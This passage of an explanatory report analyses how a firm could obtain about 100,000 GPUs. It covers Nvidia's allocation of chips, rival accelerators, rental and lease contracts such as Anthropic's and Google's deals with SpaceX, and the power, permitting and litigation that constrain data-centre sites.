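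Readers can still use lead times as a rough check on announcements. A firm that has never bought GPUs and promises 100,000 new ones within three months is probably relying on an order it placed long ago, someone else's allocation or rented machines, and it should be able to say which. Lead times usually cover only the wait until deliveries can begin, so an order of 1,389 racks could take much longer to arrive in full.

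### What a supplier weighs

Nvidia mostly does not use price to end the shortage, though in principle it could raise prices until enough buyers dropped out. Nvidia says its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in its costs, and Kress said it had absorbed higher costs to honour the prices in existing orders. It will charge more in fiscal 2028, in line with the server price rises described earlier. But as long as prices stay too low to balance supply and demand, some companies that are willing to pay will go without, and Nvidia has to choose among buyers on other grounds.

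Nvidia publishes no rules for deciding who gets its chips, but its filings and executives' remarks suggest that a buyer's credit matters a good deal. At the end of July, customers owed Nvidia $63 billion, about two months' revenue, so it loses money if a buyer fails between delivery and payment. Kress wrote that many neoclouds and AI developers were growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit could support, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*.

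Suppliers also care whether a buyer has somewhere to put the chips. Nvidia warns investors that customers may postpone purchases because they lack data centres, and a customer whose racks are still in a warehouse is unlikely to order more. The clearest evidence comes from $32 billion of agreements in which Nvidia promises to support neoclouds' revenue. Nvidia's commitment can shrink or lapse if a partner fails to get financing or to put the equipment into service on time. These terms cover Nvidia's financial support, not chip orders, but the company probably also considers a buyer's financing and site when it allocates scarce GPUs.

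A history of orders with a supplier also helps a buyer get chips. When orders exceeded capacity at Samsung's chip factories in 2026, the company set quotas that favoured existing customers, according to AI Central. Those customers are chip designers, not GPU buyers, but waits for the B300 reportedly follow the same pattern, with existing customers getting their deliveries while new orders go to the back of the queue.

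The last consideration is what the supplier gains beyond the sale. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI will rent 4.25 GW of IT capacity. In return, the campus will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia also held $99 billion of shares in other companies in July, including AI developers and neoclouds. It has a reason to help such customers grow, because Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and could come to need Nvidia less. A buyer that strengthens Nvidia against those rivals may therefore get better treatment than its size would suggest, though no public document shows Nvidia supplying a particular customer sooner for this reason.

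### Why money alone may not be enough

Some of the richest companies in the industry cannot get all the computing power they want. In March 2026 Google told Meta that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted to buy for running Google's Gemini models, and Meta told its staff to economise. Google itself rents GPUs from SpaceX, for more than twice what an owner would spend, going by the earlier cost example. Both Google and Meta can afford to build and are doing so, but they will get those chips and buildings later, and meanwhile they compete for what already exists. SpaceX may receive a third fewer Vera Rubin racks in 2027 than it wanted.

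These cases suggest that a firm can buy quick access mainly from companies that already have a place in the queue, and that this access is expensive. They don't show that chips were always the missing part. Google, for example, may have had GPUs on order but no powered building for them.

A newcomer can also buy from a server maker, which gets GPUs from Nvidia and resells them in finished systems. The newcomer then depends on the server maker's allocation, and probably comes after that company's regular customers. A firm could realistically get a few thousand GPUs this way. For 100,000, it would probably also need to deal with Nvidia directly and to have a site, financing and preferably a signed customer. Nvidia says it supports "select" neoclouds that already have strong demand and many prospective customers, criteria that most start-ups don't meet.

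IT Masters Mag reports that Nvidia attributed part of its growth in the October quarter to AI developers that had begun building their own data centres. Companies that used to rent can therefore become buyers, at least if they are already well known. Older chips may be easier to get. In the first half of its fiscal year, Nvidia took a $400 million charge for excess stock of the H200, a chip from 2024, when Chinese demand fell. A firm that accepted older hardware might wait less, but it would pay more for the same amount of computing.

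### AMD, TPUs, Trainium and custom chips

AMD's Instinct GPUs are the closest substitute, because any company can buy them and run them in its own building. In June 2026 the hosting company Rackspace agreed to install 30 MW of AMD equipment in stages between late 2026 and 2028. The deal shows that AMD will supply a company much smaller than a hyperscaler, but 30 MW is less than a third of what counts here as a large cluster, and installing it will take about two years. AMD's chips also depend on CoWoS packaging and on HBM from the same three makers that supply Nvidia. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects much higher production in 2027, but whether she is right depends partly on how much of the packaging capacity and memory Nvidia has taken.

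A buyer would also have to adapt its code, since most AI programs run first on Nvidia's software. An experienced AI developer can do this for its own models. The decision is harder for a neocloud, because it needs customers who are willing to adapt their software too.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Most outside users rent TPUs from Google, so a firm that chooses them usually gets computing time rather than hardware. Anthropic's lease of chips from Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, shows that other arrangements are possible. But Anthropic was already one of the world's largest users of AI computing, so a new firm could not expect the same terms.

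TPUs have also depended on TSMC's packaging and on HBM. Google has reportedly reserved capacity at Intel to package more than three million TPUs in 2028, using a different process, EMIB-T. If the report is right, Google would need less of TSMC's packaging capacity, which could leave more for others. The TPUs would still need memory, and Nvidia's commitments suggest that Nvidia is most worried about memory supply.

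Amazon's Trainium is even harder to own, because Amazon keeps the chips and rents them out. A private firm that only needs computing power can avoid Nvidia's queue by renting Trainium, but Amazon then decides which customers get capacity. Trainium also uses TSMC wafers and HBM.

A firm with enough money and engineers could design its own accelerator, as OpenAI has done. Anthropic has held early talks with Samsung about a chip on Samsung's newest process, according to AI Central. A firm that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin but loses Nvidia's help with suppliers. It needs wafers, packaging, substrates and memory from companies that have already promised much of their capacity to others, and rules on who may have advanced chips fabricated can also be an obstacle. Designing and testing a first chip usually takes years, so this route suits a firm that already has a cluster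 and wants a cheaper one later.

Elon Musk proposes to build chip factories too. His Terafab project, which involves Tesla and SpaceX, aims eventually to make a terawatt of AI computing capacity a year, and Intel joined it in April 2026. One analyst projects 96,000 Vera Rubin racks worldwide in 2027, which would need about 27 GW of site power. Terafab's goal is about 37 times that. Musk plans to use a manufacturing process that Intel is still developing, so Terafab is not evidence that SpaceX will have more chips in 2027. For now, Musk's companies have to wait for Nvidia's chips like other buyers.

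## Contracts for buying, leasing and renting

A firm that cannot get enough chips from a manufacturer can rent computing power from a company that already has chips. OpenAI and Anthropic grew this way and own very little of the hardware they use. Renting is faster than building and needs much less capital, but the rent can be several times what an owner would spend.

### Growing large by renting

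Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Hardware and buildings for that much computing power would have cost roughly $60 billion at the prices given earlier. OpenAI instead paid cloud providers a reported $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

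Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together used nearly half of the five developers' total and rented almost all of their share. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether OpenAI or DeepMind used more, but the low end of Anthropic's range, 842,000, is above the high end for SpaceXAI, which built its own clusters.

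DeepMind and Meta's laboratory mostly use their parent companies' machines, so an independent developer could not copy this arrangement. Even Meta has signed large contracts to rent computing power from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were not ordinary customers of their computing providers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, for example, have all invested heavily in Anthropic while selling it computing power, and a new firm should not expect a provider to invest in it too.

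### The main routes compared

| Route | Contract | Money due up front | Time to first use | Control over the machines | What the supplier learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from a chipmaker | Supply agreement, plus separate contracts for a building and power | Little for a trusted buyer, probably a large deposit for a new one | Often a year or more for a large order | Full | Who is buying, how many chips and usually where they go |
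| Buy through a server maker | Purchase order for finished servers or racks | Probably a deposit from a new customer | 14–40 weeks, plus installation | Full | Who is buying, the exact configuration and the delivery address |
| Rent a whole existing cluster | Cloud services agreement with the owner | Little; the fee can start low and rise with capacity | One to four months | Use of the whole cluster, but the owner keeps the site | How many machines the customer uses, and when |
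| Reserve capacity for several years | Agreement with a neocloud or hyperscaler, often with minimum payments | Little for a strong customer, an advance from some others | A year or more if the provider still has to build | Use of agreed capacity | Present use and plans for growth |
| Rent for a short time | Provider's standard terms or a contract for some months | Little, or payment in advance | Days or weeks for a small number of GPUs | Use only, and only until the term ends | Present use |
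| Buy second-hand | Sale agreement with the previous owner | Usually the full price | Weeks, if the buyer has a powered site | Full | Little after the sale |

The up-front payments are the least certain entries because companies rarely publish them. Large buyers seem to pay Nvidia after delivery, and some neoclouds collect advance payments from their own customers.

### Buying and leasing hardware

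Anthropic's agreement with AMD is an example of a direct purchase by a strong customer. Anthropic expects to pay more than $20 billion if it takes the full initial capacity of MI450 GPUs, with the first due in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The agreement sets no fixed dollar amount, but Anthropic can leave only if AMD seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic therefore bears much of the risk that it won't need the chips.

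The buyer also has to get the machines running. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. A first-time buyer would probably take longer, because CoreWeave had buildings, technicians and experience.

Anthropic is also trying an arrangement between buying and renting, called Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that partners will find the sites and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Anthropic is leasing Google-designed TPUs from Broadcom for five years and can't end the leases early unless there is a default. Forlini puts the rent for Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion, and Tom's Hardware puts the rent on the Broadcom leases at $161.2 billion, both without interest. The figures may differ because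 they cover different leases.

Anthropic expects this to save money in the long run and to make it less dependent on its competitors. But it also has to keep the machines busy for five years. That is a reasonable risk for a company with more demand than capacity, but a new firm doesn't know how much computing its customers will want.

### Renting Colossus

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's older site in Memphis. It expected more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Epoch AI estimates from outside evidence that the site has 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents, and cost $12.9 billion. Anthropic thus got the cluster's capacity within weeks, while a buyer of new GPUs would have waited months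 for the first delivery.

SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, sets lower fees for May and June 2026 and then the $1.25 billion a month mentioned earlier. The contracts are "Cloud Services Agreements", so this is a rental, although news reports often call it a lease. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), they also cover part of Colossus 2, which brings the total to about 325,000 GPUs. Dividing the monthly fee by only the 220,000 GPUs in Anthropic's announcement therefore gives a price of $7.80 per GPU-hour, which is nearly 50% too high.

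By October 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX had signed further agreements that raised the contract's total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which both companies expected to happen in December 2026.

SpaceX's accounts support the claim that it was already supplying more than the May contract required. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.0 billion, compared with the $3.75 billion the May contract would have brought in. Recorded revenue is better evidence of working machines than the size of a contract, because SpaceX can record it only as it provides the service.

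Google signed an agreement with SpaceX on 5 June for about 110,000 GPUs at $920 million a month. It paid less until October 2026, while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. If SpaceX had missed the 30 September deadline and a one-month grace period, Google could have ended the agreement or accepted fewer GPUs at a proportionally lower fee, according to Virginia Business.

Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) values the contract at about $30 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argue in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Google has firmly committed to much less. After 31 December 2026, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice. If Google gave notice at the start of January, it would pay for six months, or about $5.5 billion (18% of the $30 billion).

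Anthropic's larger agreement also commits it to much less than the headline figure. The non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027, and cancelling then requires 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onward, also 18% of the headline figure.

### What Google pays per GPU

Google's fee works out at $8,360 per GPU per month, or about $11.50 an hour. Anthropic's original contract comes to less than half of that, but the two companies probably rent different chips. Colossus 1 contains many older GPUs, while Google's are probably from the Blackwell generation, so a fairer comparison uses H100-equivalents:

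| | Google | Anthropic, May 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $920 million | $1.25 billion |
| GPUs | 110,000 | 325,000 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $11.46 | $5.27 |
| Estimated H100-equivalents | 278,000 | 542,000 |
| Price per H100-equivalent-hour | $4.53 | $3.16 |

In these estimates, each Blackwell GPU counts as 2.53 H100s, the figure Epoch AI uses for the GB200. Anthropic's total is Epoch's estimate for Colossus 1 plus about 105,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 2. Neither company has published its exact mix of chips. If the assumptions are roughly right, though, Google pays about 40% more than Anthropic for the same computing power, not twice as much.

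Market prices for smaller rentals are lower. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. It also reports that GPU-hour prices rose by around 30% from the start of 2026 to May. If they began the year at the 2024 level, an H100 would have cost about $2.70 to $3.00 an hour by May. Anthropic's price is close to that, while Google's is 50 to 65% higher. This is only a rough benchmark, since the market may have changed in 2025 and has moved since May.

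The fee Google pays covers GPUs, processors, memory and other components, and presumably the network, building, cooling, electricity and staff. These costs explain only part of the price. Using Epoch's electricity price and cooling allowance, power for a GB200 costs about 25 cents an hour. By the earlier estimates, owning a GB200 cluster costs about $2.30 per GPU-hour in hardware, building and electricity, before maintenance and taxes, and Google pays about five times that.

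The rest of the fee probably pays for speed, scale and the right to end the contract early. Google needed capacity while demand for its Gemini Enterprise product was growing, and Dallas Express reports that Google described the contract as a short-term bridge. SpaceX can count on only six months' rent, which would recover about half of the $10.4 billion that a cluster of 110,000 GB200s costs. It therefore has reason to charge much more than it would under a firm five-year contract.

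Price also depends on cluster size. In November 2026 Elon Musk said that rents were rising for large, interconnected clusters and falling for allocations of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*. Musk benefits from this claim because SpaceX rents out large clusters, but it is consistent with the Google contract and the technical advantage of training on closely linked chips.

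### Reserving capacity for several years

A firm that can wait may get a lower price by promising to pay for longer. Anthropic has signed contracts of this kind with three hyperscalers and two neoclouds, and its SpaceX agreement is included for comparison:

| Provider | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
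| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft doesn't fix, or for capacity it doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | If Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, or doesn't fix a serious breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | After a breach or missed delivery; $34.9 billion also depends on a building lease |
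| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The hyperscaler amounts come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the rest come from Tom's Hardware. Anthropic owes the hyperscalers' minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it. The figures for Nscale and SpaceX are maximums, so adding up the column would mix amounts Anthropic must pay with amounts it may never pay.

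Press reports of Anthropic's total commitments range from $518 billion to $895.4 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* attributes the lower figure to a Reuters report on an earlier, confidential prospectus. About 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* attributes the higher figure, which covers commitments through 2045, to a later version of the prospectus.

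The neocloud contracts, like CoreWeave's backlog, are evidence of demand for computing power, but not evidence that the clusters have been built. Nscale has to supply Vera Rubin racks, and Anthropic pays only after it has received and accepted the capacity.

Lambda's contract is less certain. IT-Online, citing GlobalData, puts Anthropic's commitment to Lambda at $35 billion. That is close to the $34.9 billion that either company can cancel if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time, so the widely reported figure may be the conditional part of the deal. Nscale and Lambda were both preparing share offerings in late 2026. If the offerings go badly, the two companies may struggle to build the capacity they have promised.

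Long contracts also put the customer at risk. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year.

Anthropic accepts this risk because it has to order capacity long before the capacity is needed. The company attributes its recent rise in revenue per dollar of computing partly to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. A young firm can rarely forecast demand that far ahead, and a provider would hesitate to build for a firm that couldn't pay if its forecast were wrong.

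### Short-term and second-hand capacity

When demand exceeds its reserved capacity, Anthropic buys computing power for short periods, which it says usually costs more per unit. Short contracts can still be very large. In the summer of 2026, SpaceX agreed to sell another $6.7 billion of cloud services for six months from October, according to Bavto (2026). SpaceX didn't name the customer, but the dates match one of Anthropic's non-cancellable periods, so the deal may be part of Anthropic's expansion.

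Most firms use short-term rental for much smaller jobs. A newcomer can rent a few hundred or a few thousand GPUs to test its software before it commits to a cluster. But when the term ends, the provider may already have promised the machines to someone else.

A firm that buys second-hand chips gets permanent control of them without waiting in a manufacturer's queue. It still needs a site, a network and people who can repair the machines, and it should check whether the manufacturer will honour the warranty. It also needs evidence of where the chips came from and that the seller was free to sell them. This route could suit a firm that wants a few thousand H100s, but no public deal suggests that a buyer could assemble 100,000 newer GPUs this way.

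### What a provider can see and stop

A chipmaker or server maker usually learns little about what an owner does with the machines after delivery. A cloud provider knows which machines its customer uses and for how long. Without reading the customer's files, it can also measure the machines' power draw and the amount of data that enters and leaves the site, which may be enough to tell a long training run from inference for users.

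Google and Anthropic keep ownership of their content, models and related data under their contracts with SpaceX, but SpaceX can still see how much of its computing they use. Anthropic warns in its share-offering filing that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and use it to compete. Anthropic buys from many suppliers, so each sees only part of its demand, while a small firm with one provider reveals much more to that provider.

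Providers can also limit what a customer gets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic warns that they may serve themselves first. SpaceX has the same conflict. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that SpaceX described the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity and acknowledged that it must balance the customer's needs against its own, such as training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2.

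Both SpaceX and its customers can leave on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX decided that it needed the chips for Grok, Anthropic would have three months to replace several hundred thousand GPUs. That would be expensive for SpaceX, since Anthropic provides over a third of its revenue. A customer that provides only 1% of a provider's revenue is not protected in this way.

A new developer whose models run on only one type of chip at one provider has less room to negotiate and more to lose if the contract ends. Anthropic has software that divides its work among Nvidia and AMD GPUs, TPUs and Trainium at different providers, but says this took years of investment to build.

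### Identity checks

Because cloud providers know who rents large amounts of computing power, some researchers have proposed that governments use them to oversee AI development. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed proposal for providers to act as regulatory intermediaries by securing the hardware, keeping records, verifying what large customers are doing and helping enforce the rules. In 2023, Egan and Heim, who both worked on the 2024 paper, had proposed identity checks for the largest users.

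In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. It had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The revocation did not end the proposal for identity checks, which was based on a separate 2021 order from his first term.

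Providers screen their customers' names and owners because US sanctions law forbids companies to serve certain people and organisations. A provider that sets aside thousands of GPUs for one customer will also want evidence that the customer can pay. Neither check establishes what the customer plans to train. Export-control law can add checks on foreign customers, and a 2026 US rule deals with their remote access to chips.

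Identity checks have little effect on contracts like Google's, because SpaceX already knows who its customer is. They matter more when a customer uses a shell company or splits its work among several providers, none of which sees the total. The 2024 proposal would have helped most in those cases, but only if providers shared their records with a regulator that could combine them.

### Routes for three kinds of buyer

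A firm with several billion dollars and no track record could afford to rent a large cluster before it could realistically buy one. By the earlier estimate, 100 MW of IT power supports about 46,000 GPUs of the kind in Colossus 2. At Google's price, renting them would cost $385 million a month, or $4.6 billion a year. The firm would still have to find an owner with that much spare capacity, and the owner might prefer a better-known customer.

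| Buyer | Best way to start | Route to a larger cluster | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich newcomer | Rent up to a few thousand GPUs for some months | Rent a whole existing cluster if an owner has one to spare, while ordering racks through a server maker for a site with power | Suppliers and providers favour customers they know |
| Funded AI developer | Reserve capacity with two or more hyperscalers or neoclouds | Rent an existing cluster while the reserved capacity is under construction, then lease hardware directly | Minimum payments may exceed revenue, and some providers are competitors |
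| Established cloud firm | Buy directly from chipmakers for its own sites | Sign multi-year customers before ordering, and rent from another owner if construction is late | Chips and power have to arrive at the same time |

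## Utility and permit records: sites and electricity

A firm with money and a signed chip order still needs a cooled building with enough electricity to run the chips. A data centre takes roughly one and a half to three years to build, while a new high-voltage line or a large gas turbine can take five or more. Utilities, regulators and courts publish records of much of this work, so outsiders can check a site more easily than a chip order.

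### The power that 100,000 GPUs need

The calculation starts with the racks and adds everything around them. The table does this for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks:

| Step | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Racks (100,000 ÷ 72) | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Power per rack | 120–140 kW | up to 220 kW |
| All racks | 167–194 MW | 306 MW |
| All computing equipment (× 1.14) | 190–221 MW | 348 MW |
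| Whole site, hyperscaler (× 1.2) | 228–266 MW | 417 MW |
| Whole site, other owners (× 1.4) | 266–310 MW | 487 MW |

The factor of 1.14 is the ratio of all computing equipment to GPU servers alone at Colossus 2. The last two rows use Epoch AI's default allowances for cooling and other overheads. Bernstein allows less for these and gets 390 MW for Rubin, the figure used in the earlier cost example. Because the supply has to cover peak rather than average demand, a newcomer would need around 300 MW for Blackwell GPUs and 400 to 500 MW for Rubin.

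### How long each part takes

Firms get this power from the grid, from on-site generators, or from both. To connect to the grid, a firm applies to the local utility, whose engineers study whether existing lines and power plants can handle the extra load. The utility then builds whatever is missing, often including a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming supply.

Official figures cover only some of these steps. *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) summarises a workshop report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and adds figures from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that works with utilities. *US power companies face long waits for transformers amid data center surge* (Balaraman, 2026) covers transformers, and Quartz relays figures for lines and buildings from the trade magazine POWER.

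| Part | Waiting time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New high-voltage lines | 5–10 years to plan, permit and energise | Quartz |
| Large power transformers | more than 160 weeks | Balaraman |
| Large gas turbines | more than 5 years for some models | The Vanguard USA |
| Smaller gas turbines | 18–36 months | The Vanguard USA |
| Data centre, from siting to operation | 18–36 months | Quartz |

How long a data centre waits for grid power depends mostly on the capacity and equipment the utility already has. A site beside a substation with spare capacity may need no new line, while one that needs a new transformer could wait three years unless the utility ordered ahead. Roseville Electric Utility now buys equipment five years in advance. Mondaq's *How The Data Center Boom Is Squeezing Oilfield Services Companies* cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory median of more than five years, but that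 figure is for power plants that want to sell electricity, so it doesn't show how long a data centre would wait.

Gas turbines are scarce because orders exceed what factories can produce. Customers ordered about 100 GW of them in 2025, up from 58 GW in 2024. A rich firm can buy another customer's place in the queue, as it can with chips. According to The Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026), Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to pay $3.4 billion to take over orders placed by OnePwr, a Texas company. OnePwr had made the orders two years earlier and apparently could not finance them. The deal covers up to 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators, plus engineering and construction, at about $2,000 per kilowatt, with delivery expected within two years. An EPRI manager's column in Utility Dive puts new gas turbines at about $3,000 per kilowatt, though the two prices may not cover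 the same work.

The evidence on cooling and labour comes from individual projects, because no public body keeps a waiting list for chillers or electricians. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, followed a Nebius site in New Jersey through satellite images and public statements. In March 2025 its developer, which had never built a US data centre, promised 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and the mechanical and electrical work took much longer. In mid-December workers were still installing half the chillers on the first 50 MW building, and only about 25 MW was running. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, says skilled construction workers are also hard to find.

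Getting local consent can add years. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, the developers of a large campus for Oracle planned two gas plants and requested a limit for each of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A plant that exceeds 250 tons counts as a major source of pollution and faces a stricter review. State officials wrote that the plants could emit 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and moved its decision from April to July 2026.

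Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells such forecasts, so the 2029 date deserves some caution, but the permit dates come from public filings.

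### Colossus 1 and 2

At Colossus 1, xAI (now SpaceXAI) avoided the longest waits by using an existing building and its own generators. It moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis and, by its own account, built the first 100,000-GPU cluster there in 122 days in 2024. It ran as many as 35 gas turbines, which the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, said had no permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

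For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis and the turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote that it understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a trailer, so it did not require an air permit. According to the NAACP's complaint, the turbines were installed between August and December 2025, The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the view that such turbines were exempt, as Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports.

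The NAACP sued in April 2026, when it counted at least 27 turbines totaling at least 495 MW. It estimates they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the level that caused trouble in New Mexico. The court has not yet tested that estimate.

The company kept adding turbines during the lawsuit. It had 59 in July (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, 2026) and 69 by October (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). If the later turbines are the same average size as the first 27, the plant could supply about 1,260 MW. The whole site would need 1,140 to 1,320 MW to support the IT power that Epoch AI estimated for June, so the gas turbines alone could have powered most or all of it.

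On 19 October Judge Debra Brown refused to let the Justice Department end the lawsuit, which the department had called a threat to national security. On 30 October she ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules and let the lawsuit proceed. She has not decided whether the company broke the law, or whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which could stop the turbines before a final judgment. The company said in August that it would replace the turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year. Mississippi normally lets trailer-mounted turbines run for 12 months, but it has given some of the company's turbines another five months because their permanent replacements are late.

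Colossus 2 still went from no working chips to nearly a gigawatt of IT power in the nine months to June 2026. Its projected time from the start of construction to a gigawatt was 12 months, the shortest of the five gigawatt sites that Quartz expected in 2026. These dates are approximate because Epoch AI gets evidence only at intervals and gives the earliest date at which it expects a site to have reached each milestone.

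### What another firm could copy

Another firm could look for an empty factory or warehouse. This would save most of the time needed to put up a shell, but the firm would still have to do the cooling and electrical work. It could also use smaller turbines or engines until the utility connects the site, if it can find any for sale or rent. Sites that would generate some or all of their own power make up under 10% of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity, according to Patrizio. S&P Global reports that about 55 GW of on-site generation is in the early stages of construction in North America, and that gas supplies about 80% of on-site power.

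The legal side of xAI's Memphis project is harder to copy. xAI could build first because Mississippi accepted that a turbine on a trailer counted as mobile, and the Justice Department later sided with the company. A firm that tried this in Mississippi today would face the October ruling, although a higher court could still overturn it.

By mid-2026 SpaceX also had a strong reason to keep its turbines running. Google and Anthropic were renting its GPUs, so a year without power would probably have cost it far more than a lawsuit. A start-up with no customers gains much less from speed, and its lenders may insist on permits before they release money.

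### Limits imposed in 2026

Texas imposed the most important limit. Requests to connect large users to ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to more than 474 GW in August 2026, five times its record demand. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue. ERCOT immediately stopped approving data centres of 75 MW or more to start service and postponed Batch Zero, its first study of large users as a group. On 21 September Abbott halted environmental permits for data centres.

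The state resumed those permits in mid-November. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* points out that a permit to build is not a grid connection, and that nobody had found a public notice lifting the grid pause as of 28 November, although a widely shared story claimed after the permits resumed that Texas had lifted its freeze. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them on 17 December.

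A firm may be able to avoid the pause by building in one of the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT, or by generating all its own power without connecting to the grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The security that ERCOT requires is a much smaller problem for a funded buyer. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) puts it at $50,000 per megawatt to join Batch Zero, or about $15 million for a 300 MW site. That is tiny beside the cost of the cluster, but it may deter a developer with little more than an option on land.

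Moratoriums elsewhere have mostly affected places with few data centres. Legislators in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills by April 2026, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and the four Indiana counties that they list as having enacted moratoriums had no data centres. But in September, after they wrote, the board of Loudoun County in northern Virginia voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Loudoun has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, so a firm can no longer safely assume that moratoriums happen only where few developers want to build.

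Opposition to individual projects is more common. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted at least 75 projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). Many of these projects may never have had financing or equipment on order, so the $130 billion value Data Center Watch assigns them probably overstates what opponents stopped.

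The federal government mostly wants to make connections faster, but it has not set a national rule. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power lines, to consider reforms for users above 20 MW (POWER, *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*, 2026). On 18 June 2026 FERC told each regional grid operator under its authority to show that its rules deal adequately with large users or to propose changes (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation*, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

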